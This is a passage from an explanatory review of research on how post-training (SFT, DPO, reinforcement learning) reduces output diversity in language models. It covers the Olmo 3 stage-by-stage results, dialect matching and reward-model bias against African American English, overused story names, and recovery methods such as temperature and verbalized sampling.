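The experiment has two gaps. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to scores designed for short texts and to the greater length of RLHF answers. Their diversity results also leave out the base model, so they show that RLHF reduced variety below the level of SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed.

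*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs at each step in a controlled series of models. The two need not change together, since a model can assign similar probabilities to many next words at almost every point in a text and still keep producing the same story. SFT and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently, so which stage appears to reduce variety can depend on which kind a researcher measures.

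### The Olmo 3 comparison

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks output diversity from the base model through each later stage of training. It uses Olmo 3, a family of open models with public versions from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks covering summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and value-laden questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt. For models that reason before they answer, they compared only the final answers.

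The models were trained from the same base model in three ways. The Think models are trained to reason at length. They go through SFT on about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models are trained to answer directly. They start from the Think model after its SFT stage and go through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

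The table gives the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. Among 16 answers, the effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

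The SFT figure for Instruct combines two rounds of training. The first round, shared with Think, left 38% of the base model's variety. The second round raised this to 62%. DPO then removed 23 points, the largest drop after the shared first round. The drop was much larger on some tasks than on others. On one test of code reasoning, DPO removed 63 points, while the two rounds of SFT together removed 9.

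### Why the data matter as well as the method

Each method's effect on variety differed between the two routes. SFT on the Think data greatly reduced variety, and SFT on the Instruct data then increased it on 13 of the 15 tasks. DPO reduced variety by 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct. The same reinforcement learning method slightly increased variety in Think and slightly reduced it in Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, however, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

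Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early fall in Think's variety to its two teacher models, whose answers resemble one another. This left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct data came from more sources, so more variety remained until DPO. This fits the update rule for SFT, under which training a narrow model on broader data should make its outputs more varied.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the effect of sources more directly. They fine-tuned models on synthetic data from different numbers of sources and found that more diverse sources could reduce the collapse. The Olmo 3 comparison can't isolate this effect, because the Instruct data also leave out the reasoning and add examples of calling software functions. Its developers chose each dataset for a purpose rather than assigning the data at random. Instruct also started from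 a model that had already narrowed, so its recovery doesn't show what the same data would do to a base model.

Some of the recovered variety also came from low-quality outputs. After the second round of SFT, a judge model rated Instruct's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles above the reference summaries 20% of the time, compared with 97% for Think after SFT. But the second round also increased variety among correct answers to math problems, so errors don't account for all of the recovery.

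Both routes ended with about a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not its final level. That conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two such routes, one of which branches off from the other.

The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, but most of them also improved little. Their first answers to GSM8K problems were correct 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge rated their stories about even with the base model's. They may therefore have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little. The type of reward also made some difference. The model trained on checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and one trained on code kept 88%.

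### Is the reasoning format to blame?

Think's answers might be alike because the model reasons to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered without reasoning first. They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights.

Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, its embedding diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. But the summaries also got much worse. The judge preferred 50% of the news summaries to the references, down from 98%, and 13% of the Reddit summaries, down from 38%. So most of the extra variety could come from bad summaries.

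### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, the Olmo 3 study separates the removal of wrong answers from the loss of good alternatives. It computes embedding diversity for all 16 answers, then for only the correct ones. If training only removed wrong answers, diversity among the correct ones would stay the same. The fall in diversity among correct answers, divided by the fall among all answers, gives the share of the loss that comes from narrowing rather than from removing wrong answers.

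The study puts this share at about 83% on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements, and at 57% to 64% on mathematics. For short programming problems, it gives 38% on the MBPP benchmark and under 10% on HumanEval. The published scores also allow a calculation for the final Instruct model alone:

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Genuine narrowing as a share of the fall |
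|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Most of these shares are close to the reported ones, but the share for MBPP is very different. It is 65% for the final Think model, so narrowing among correct programs accounts for most of the loss on MBPP in both finished models, not 38% of it.

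A small share can also accompany a large loss of variety among good answers, and a large share a small loss, because the share depends on how many varied mistakes the base model made. Correct MBPP programs lost 70% of their spread, more than correct answers on any other task in the table, including IFEval. Correct HumanEval programs lost about 26%. Program structure shows a similar contrast. Correct MBPP programs became more alike in both final models, while correct HumanEval programs changed little in Instruct and became somewhat more alike in Think.

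The HumanEval figure is based on very little data. Measuring spread takes at least two correct programs for the same problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score for correct programs comes from at most 23 problems. The other tasks have a milder version of this flaw, because the base model's correct answers come disproportionately from easy problems. If easy problems have fewer different solutions, the comparison understates how much training narrowed the correct answers.

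IFEval has the opposite weakness. Even a dull or confused answer counts as correct if it meets requirements that a program can check, such as a rule about format. Some of the 83% may therefore come from removing poor answers that followed the rules.

Evidence from tasks with reliable checks still shows that post-training does more than remove errors. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by Lake, Choi and Durrett, argues that quality control and the merging of several answers into one longer reply explain most of the variety lost in open-ended replies. The evidence from tasks with reliable checks fits less well with this stronger position.

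Variety among correct answers is useful when a user takes the most common of several answers. On the algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both had about 49% accuracy, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

### Stories, contested questions and vocabulary

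Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so the study uses a judge model to compare their quality. On creative writing prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. The judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost variety was surely bad writing, but pairwise comparisons can't show whether readers would also have liked some of the missing stories.

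The wording of the stories became more varied at the same time. Think's word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by word sequences alone, post-training would appear to have made the stories far more diverse. The base model may have scored low because base models tend to repeat themselves, which reduces the number of distinct sequences. On GSM8K and HumanEval, word-sequence variety fell.

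On prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes contested and value-laden topics, both final models lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity. Karouzos and colleagues say that Think lost the most diversity on value-laden tasks because two teacher models can't represent the range of perspectives such questions require. But Think lost 80% on XSum, a set of news summaries, and only 48% on WildBench, which the study also classes as value-laden. The large losses on PRISM therefore don't show that training narrows opinions more than other content.

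The two routes differed more on contradictions. The base model scored 1.09 on PRISM, so its answers contradicted one another more than they agreed. Think stayed above 1, at 1.04, while Instruct fell to 0.95. Instruct's answers may therefore have converged in their positions as well as their phrasing. The score doesn't show whether Think's remaining contradictions are different points of view or simple inconsistency.

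Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are a clearer sign that acceptable answers were lost. The base model answered 10% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, and the final models answered 8% or 9%. With 16 attempts, the base model answered 28.5% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 19% to 20% for the final models. Removing wrong answers can't lower the share of questions answered correctly, so some correct answers that the base model gave occasionally had become too unlikely to appear in 16 attempts.

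### What the sampling settings leave out

The Olmo 3 study can't track very rare forms, even in the base model, because it sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p is a common setting that, at this value, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. At a temperature of 0.6, the shop's chatbot would open with "Hello" or "Hi" about 97% of the time, up from 90%, so the top-p cutoff would remove "Hey" and "Howdy" altogether. The measured losses therefore concern answers that were already fairly common.

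These settings do not explain the fall itself. With its recommended settings, the base model had an average embedding diversity of 0.368 instead of 0.323, so the drop after training would have been slightly larger.

The results also come from one model family at one size, and the drops may be bigger in larger models, as Springer and colleagues found.

### Why other studies blame other stages

Khoriaty and colleagues tested an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, with a different kind of score. It measures how poorly a base model predicts the last of several answers to a prompt after reading the others. They drew 10 answers to each of 300 prompts at temperature 1, without excluding any tokens from sampling. Variety fell at SFT, again at DPO and again at reinforcement learning. The score also penalizes text that the scoring model rates as implausible, so the fall is unlikely to be only the removal of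 nonsense. But the penalty is imperfect. In a test on artificial data, one scoring model gave garbled answers a higher score (0.29) than coherent ones (0.19).

For mathematical reasoning, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) places the loss of variety at SFT. Pass@k fell quickly during SFT, and neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored it. Klypa and Cherednichenko also found that SFT narrowed outputs across several model families. They included three models that had completed only pretraining, because undisclosed earlier fine-tuning could hide the effect of SFT. By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on story writing that found the steepest drop at DPO.

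These findings conflict only if each stage always removes the same amount of variety. DPO can remove a lot of variety from a model that still has it and little from a model that SFT has already narrowed. Kirk and colleagues could find a large drop at RLHF because their SFT model was still varied, however much it had already lost. To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, researchers would have to train one base model with every combination of several datasets and methods. The Olmo 3 models cover only the combinations that their developers chose.

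## Do minority dialects and uncommon wordings disappear from models' replies?

Dialects offer a more direct test than diversity scores of whether rare forms disappear, because researchers can count individual dialect features while holding the content fixed. For example, "My sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" differs from "my sister, who keeps dragging me to the movies" only in grammar, so the content can't explain any difference in how a model responds to the two.

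### What ChatGPT kept and what it dropped

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English, written by native speakers. For each variety, the researchers chose ten distinctive features, such as the missing "a" in the Kenyan English sentence "All I wish you is happy stay". Two reviewers then counted these features in the messages and the replies, and the table gives their averages.

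| Variety | Replies as a share of messages | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

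The model's replies kept nine of the ten British features, but eight of those are also standard in American English, so the British figure overstates how much the model adapted. British spelling was about 40 percentage points less common in the replies than in the messages.

Among the other eight varieties, the model kept more features from those with more potential speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain this. The evidence is weak because they estimated speaker numbers from national populations, and the replies to five varieties contained only one or two features each. The features the model kept were mostly vocabulary, often a word copied from the message. The study also tested only finished models, so it can't show whether post-training removed the other features or the base model already lacked them.

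### Do reward models mark dialect down?

If reward models give lower scores to text in a minority dialect, RLHF will make language models less likely to write in it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models do this, using 1,843 items from a public benchmark, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They rewrote every text in African American English using rules for grammar and spelling, then ran 17 reward models on both versions.

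All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the African American English version, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the Standard English version of an answer higher than the African American English version, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, even when the prompt was in African American English. These models would therefore reward a switch to Standard English. Because the gaps are in standard deviations, they can't go directly into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum.

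Part of the penalty may be for badly written text rather than for the dialect. The spelling rules produced phrases such as "deh owner of deh device" and "lans of credit". In their developers' own evaluation, speakers of the dialect rated some of the output only 3 out of 5 on average for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets. On these, six models scored Standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test is also imperfect, because reward models usually score replies to prompts, not standalone tweets. Still, the conflicting results leave it unclear how much of the penalty is for the dialect and how much is for clumsy imitations of it.

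*The Dialect Tax* (2026) argues that dialect gaps enter at every stage of building a language model, and that looking for a single source hides the problem. Measuring each stage's contribution requires comparing the same model before and after that stage.

### The same request in several dialects

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for ten open model lineages, each a series of successive releases of one model. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and used rules to rewrite each one in British, Australian, African American and Appalachian English, Nigerian Pidgin, and Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore). They also made an informal and a formal Standard English version of each request.

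A model can repeat a dialect feature just by copying the request, or use a word such as "y'all" with everyone. To exclude copying, the researchers ignored quotations and any part of a reply that shared four consecutive words with the request. They then measured the density D of a variety's features, which is the number of times a text uses them divided by the number of places where it could have. The convergence ratio compares replies to the dialect requests with replies to their Standard English twins:

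CR = [ D(replies to dialect) − D(replies to Standard) ] / [ D(dialect requests) − D(Standard requests) ]

Suppose the dialect requests use dialect features in 50% of the possible places and the Standard requests use them in none. If the model uses them in 6% of places when replying to the dialect requests and 1% when replying to the Standard ones, the ratio is (6 − 1)/50, or 0.10. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the model uses the features equally often in both sets of replies. For spelling and some dialects, the replies had too few possible places to count, so the researchers used features per 100 words.

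The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. A base model's behavior depends on how the researcher presents the request, so it has three rows.

| Version | British spelling | African American English | Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain continuation | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| Base, chat format | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| Base, transcript of a conversation | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| After SFT | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
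| After DPO | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Between the transcript format and DPO, the model lost about two thirds of its tendency to match British spelling. DPO reduced this tendency in nine of the ten lineages, and reduced matching of informal Standard English in all ten. OLMo-2-7B still matched formal requests somewhat after DPO (ratio 0.141). Post-training therefore moved replies towards one standard when requests used British spelling or any informal style, not only when they used stigmatized dialects.

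The model barely matched African American English even before post-training, so most of the shortage on these requests came from the base model. The results on real writing are less clear. Kou and colleagues also used 225 tweets in African American English, each paired with a human translation into Standard English. The base model's ratio was 0.003 in the transcript format, 0.080 in plain continuation and 0.150 in the chat format, and after SFT it was 0.008. Compared with plain continuation or the chat format, SFT removed almost all of a noticeable tendency to match the dialect. Of the four lineages with a base model in this test, only OLMo-2-13B had a lower ratio after DPO than in all three base formats.

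OLMo-2-7B could still produce these features after DPO. When the prompt asked for African American English, the model used them at 57% of the rate in authentic text. The change is therefore in what the model writes by default, when the prompt doesn't ask for the dialect.

### Reading an update apart from the replies

Two models can both answer everyone in Standard English even though training has changed their underlying probabilities in different ways. To detect such differences, Kou and colleagues took a Standard English reply and rewrote it in the user's variety, keeping the content the same. They then measured how much each training stage changed the average log-probability per token of each version:

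u(x, y) = [ log p_after(y | x) − log p_before(y | x) ] / (number of tokens in y)

Here x is the request and y the reply. They call the following quantity the matching bonus:

[ u(dialect request, dialect reply) − u(dialect request, Standard reply) ] − [ u(Standard request, dialect reply) − u(Standard request, Standard reply) ]

Suppose an update lowers the dialect reply by 0.05 relative to the Standard one when the user writes in dialect, and by 0.03 when the user writes in Standard English. The bonus is the difference between these changes, −0.05 − (−0.03) = −0.02, so the shared loss of 0.03 cancels out. The bonus therefore measures how training changed the model's tendency to adapt to the user, not whether it made the dialect less likely overall.

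DPO's matching bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten lineages. For British and Australian spelling, it was not detectably negative in nine of the ten. After adjustment for the length of each matching reply and its likelihood before DPO, DPO favored matching these two prestige spellings over matching the stigmatized dialects, African American English and Singlish, in all ten lineages. The average difference was 0.020 per token, which over a 100-token reply multiplies the odds of a matching reply by about seven.

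Kou and colleagues did not include this comparison in the plan they registered before the main experiment. The planned analysis also gave a positive effect in nine lineages, but the effect was clearly above zero in only two. The effect pooled across lineages was 0.006, with a 95% interval from −0.030 to 0.041. The result from all ten lineages therefore needs a fresh test.

Several of their registered predictions failed:

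- They expected the gap between prestige and stigmatized varieties in the replies to grow most during DPO. By the end of DPO it had shrunk in all ten lineages, because the model had matched prestige forms more to begin with and so had more to lose.
- They expected post-trained models to keep matching informal Standard English while neglecting stigmatized dialects, but matching of both fell close to zero.
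- They expected replies to dialect speakers to be more formal than replies to equally informal users of Standard English. After DPO, they were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons.

### How much dialect does the training data need?

The preference data contain very little dialect. Automatic detectors found features of African American English or Singlish in 0.81% of the prompts used for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% of those for Tülu 3, another open model. These figures are probably too high, because when experts checked a sample of detections in real chatbot requests, they confirmed only 3 of 13 for African American English and none of 5 for Singlish.

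The preference data for OLMo-2-7B don't show raters rejecting dialect. When prompts had apparent features of African American English, the chosen and rejected replies contained the dialect to the same degree in 87% of pairs, and the average difference across all pairs was close to zero. The model seems to have learned to default to Standard English from seeing large amounts of it, rather than from direct penalties on dialect.

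To see whether different data would change the default, Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, using 120,000 of its original preference pairs. They added pairs in which the chosen reply was the rejected one rewritten in the user's dialect. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or even 20,000 pairs (14% of the total) made no detectable difference on features that the new pairs had left out. With 60,000 added pairs, a third of the total, the convergence ratio rose in all four training runs, by 0.023 to 0.090. They had predicted that matching would rise steadily with the number of added pairs, but it did not.

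These one-sided pairs had side effects. The model began to use dialect with people who wrote in Standard English, and in some runs its Singlish was several times denser than the user's. To prevent this, the researchers designed calibrated accommodation pairs, which combine three kinds of comparison:

- For a dialect request, a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message beats a Standard English reply.
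- For a dialect request, that same reply also beats one with dialect features in every sentence.
- For a Standard English request, a Standard English reply beats one full of dialect.

The table compares models trained with 60,000 added pairs of each type. The control pairs contain only Standard English replies.

| Added pairs | Convergence on features left out of training | Singlish density, relative to the user's | Dialect features per 100 words, for Standard English users |
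|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| One-sided | 0.045 | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Calibrated | 0.176 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The calibrated pairs increased dialect matching without adding dialect to replies for other users or weakening instruction following, but they met only two of the five criteria set in advance. Replies in African American English had only 17% of the user's density of dialect features, about the same as with one-sided pairs. When users asked for Standard English, replies still contained 0.68 dialect features per 100 words. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the calibrated pairs raised convergence by only 0.017, compared with 0.154 for one-sided pairs.

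Part of the large gain in the table also comes from better construction of the pairs. When the researchers rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the newer method, convergence rose by 0.201, slightly more than with calibrated pairs, but the Singlish replies had ten times the density of dialect features in the user's messages. Calibration therefore helps mainly by limiting excessive dialect. Without the comparisons that penalize too much dialect, convergence rose by 0.583, but replies to explicit requests for Standard English contained more than seven dialect features per 100 words. SFT on the matching replies, followed by DPO on the control pairs, had no effect on convergence. Either SFT was too weak to change the model's default, or the later DPO reversed its effect.

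### Rare names that became common

Uncommon words do not always disappear. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four current models for a story 20,000 times in total, using five versions of a request such as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half contained "lighthouse", and about a quarter had a character named Elias.

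These words are rare in published fiction and in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose training data is public. The table gives their frequency per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

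Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, or about 4%, contain any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the model learned the pattern from these few stories, but they did not test this by training a model without them. They speculate that training to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters makes the model more likely to write such harmless stories.

The words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT and 8.0% of the chosen stories used for DPO. The higher DPO figure alone doesn't show that raters liked the words, because it leaves out the rejected stories. If those contained the words just as often, the comparisons would not train the model to favor them.

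A name can be rare in general and still be the most likely choice when a story needs one. Suppose a model can choose from 1,000 names, one with a probability of 1% and the others with about 0.1% each. If training raises every probability to the third power and rescales, as a strong typicality bias could, the leading name rises to about 51%. The same sharpening that removes most names can therefore make one uncommon name dominant, though this example doesn't prove that typicality bias made Elias common in models' stories. Whether a form gains or loses probability depends on the alternatives in that context, not on its overall frequency in text.

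*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied repeated names in 44,782 stories, collected from 20 models in four languages using different prompting methods. With ordinary prompts, the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories shared a name averaged 7.3%, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally common names. The models overused a popular name as well as obscure ones. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the birth register, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

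Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced repetition, but other names became common instead, such as Hemlock in one model's stories. The share of characters in English stories with names found in official records also fell from 52% to 20%, as the models often invented names rather than using the many ordinary ones that had been underused. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success when the model generated several sets of names and a program rejected those it had already used too often. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4% without retraining and kept the share of real names much closer to its original level.

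None of these names was measured in a base model, so neither study shows how much each training stage contributed.

### Rarity or prestige?

A form can become less common in models' replies because it is rare, so the model gives it a low probability, or because people treat it as inferior, however common it is. These causes are hard to separate because writers tend to avoid stigmatized forms in published text, which also makes them rare in training data. A clean test would compare forms that differ only in prestige, and forms that differ only in likelihood.

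The adjusted comparison by Kou and colleagues comes closest to the first of these tests. Since it accounts for how likely each matching reply was before DPO, rarity alone can't easily explain why African American English and Singlish did worse than British and Australian spelling. But it compares spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so the gap could come from the kind of feature rather than its prestige. Singlish particles and British spelling are both tied to individual words, yet their matching bonuses had opposite signs in seven of the ten lineages. This makes the kind of feature a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

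The same analysis gives little evidence that rarity is the cause. In four of the five OLMo lineages with published estimates, the matching bonus was larger for replies that had been less likely before DPO, although most of these effects were small. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was large enough that DPO appeared to favor the stigmatized dialects without the adjustment. However, the matching bonus cancels out any loss that occurs with every user, so it would not detect whether DPO made all unlikely wordings rarer.

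Prestige doesn't fully explain which varieties models match, either. Models lost much of their tendency to match British spelling despite its high prestige. Kou and colleagues tested five deployed chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all five almost never matched African American English, with ratios of at most 0.009. The researchers also class Nigerian Pidgin as stigmatized, yet the chatbots' ratios for it ranged from 0.116 to 0.502, and three of the five matched it more than they matched British spelling. Chatbots may match Pidgin more often because it differs enough from Standard English for them to answer it as they would a separate language.

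Post-training lowered the overall level of matching, but the ranking of varieties from most to least matched was largely in place beforehand. The OLMo-2-7B base model already matched prestige varieties more than stigmatized ones, and the ranking changed little after DPO.

### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

People who write in a dialect may not want a model to reply in it, so a convergence ratio of 1 is not necessarily the goal. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations, such as using a work assistant, getting help from customer service or having software complete a text message. Most preferred either Standard English or an option to switch. Participants favored Standard English in formal settings such as email and were more open to African American English in casual ones. They found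 automatic dialect matching more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere.

How well a model imitates a dialect also matters. Fleisig and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-3.5 to match the user's style, native speakers rated its replies as more stereotyping and as showing less understanding of the message. GPT-4's replies were warmer and showed more understanding, but their stereotyping was even worse. By contrast, the 228 Black Americans who judged texts for Sandoval and colleagues found model-written African American English as authentic as transcribed speech, and not mocking or offensive. Those models were given several real examples first and continued someone else's words rather than replying to a user. Even a convincing imitation may be unwelcome. Mire and colleagues cite *Finding a Voice* (Finch and colleagues, 2025), in which speakers of African American English rated a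 chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used Standard English.

Kou and colleagues conclude that speakers of a dialect should decide whether and when a model replies in it. On that view, counting a dialect's features in replies can show that it has become rarer, but whether it is underrepresented depends on how often its speakers would choose replies in it.

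## Can the missing outputs still be obtained after training?

A model can produce a form when asked even if it doesn't do so by default, as OLMo-2-7B did with African American English. Steerability is how well a model produces a form on request.

If training has changed only what the model produces by default, a user can still get a missing form by asking for it, but they have to know what is missing. Raising the temperature or requesting several answers at once could also recover missing outputs without the user having to name them.

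### Raising the temperature

Temperature can exactly reverse narrowing when training has multiplied every logit by the same factor. If training doubled every logit in the pie example, a temperature of 2 would halve them and restore the base model's probabilities. But training rarely scales all the logits equally. Suppose it moved "apples" to 8, "cherries" to 4, "gravel" to 0 and "quinces" to −1, perhaps because raters rejected a few replies about quinces and never saw one about gravel.

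| Next word | Base model, T = 1 | Fine-tuned, T = 1 | Fine-tuned, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples | 70.4% | 98.2% | 72.3% |
| cherries | 25.9% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| quinces | 3.5% | 0.01% | 3.6% |
| gravel | 0.2% | 0.03% | 5.0% |

A temperature of 3 brings quinces back to about their old rate, but gravel is now more common than quinces and more than 25 times as common as in the base model. Since temperature never changes the ranking, no temperature can make quinces more common than gravel again.

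Mistakes also add up over a long reply. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being a mistake, a 100-token reply has about an 82% chance of containing none. At 5% per token, that chance is 0.6%.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, prove a general limit. They measure precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, and recall, the share of the reference distribution that the model covers. At temperature T, precision can be no higher than

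(S / V^L) × exp(Z L / T)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, L is the length of the text, S is the number of acceptable texts of that length, and Z is the largest gap between any two logits. As T rises, the exponential approaches 1, which leaves the fraction of all possible token strings that are acceptable. That fraction is practically zero. A similar limit applies to recall when it takes account of how much probability the model gives to acceptable texts.

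In one study's experiments with programming problems and stories, raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before recall began to fall. In a simpler multiplication task, where some digits were deliberately made rare in the training data, recall first rose and then dropped to zero. A moderate increase in temperature can therefore help, but the study concludes that raising the temperature works best on models already trained to cover a wide range of outputs.

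### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also designed verbalized sampling, a prompting method to get around the collapse. The user asks the model for several replies to the same request, usually five, and a probability for each. The user can also ask for only unusual replies, such as those with probabilities below 10%. The user can then keep the whole set, or a program can draw one reply according to the stated probabilities.

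Suppose the shop's chatbot has collapsed and always says "Hello". If asked for several greetings and their probabilities, it might list "Hello" at 60%, "Hi" at 25%, "Hey" at 10% and "Howdy" at 5%. A program that picked greetings with these probabilities would use "Howdy" in about one in 20 conversations.

The method can work even if the model always gives its single most likely reply, because the most likely reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities as well makes the most likely reply resemble the range of answers the model learned in pretraining.

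In creative writing tests, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much embedding diversity as direct prompting, which asks for one answer at a time. Another test used the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at different stages of training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4%. After DPO, direct prompting scored 10.8%, while verbalized sampling scored about 30%, two thirds of the base model's level. Like other diversity scores, these can't show whether the kinds of poem that training had made rare came back.

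People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. Also asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories, but it may not help at all with simple factual questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 92.8% to 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model's coverage rose slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

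The extra variety can be useful in training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 math problems with each prompting method and trained smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three math tests was 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling, 34.3% with problems from plain lists, and 30.6% with problems requested one at a time.

The main drawback is that a user who needs one reply has to generate five. The basic method also lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Combining the method with a higher temperature improved the trade-off between quality and diversity.

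### Do the stated probabilities match anything?

When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus (KL divergence 0.12). *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that these checks used closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. Even for these sets, how often documents mention an answer may differ from how often a base model would give it when asked.

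For open-ended answers, the stated numbers can't be the probabilities of the exact texts. If each token in a 30-token joke has a probability of 50%, the whole joke has a probability of about one in a billion, so a stated 15% could at most be the probability of that general kind of joke.

The distribution a model states can also differ greatly from the one obtained by sampling it repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose destinations for travelers flying from one airport. The model's repeated single choices were concentrated on very few destinations, while the distribution it stated was much broader. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 hardly narrowed the gap.

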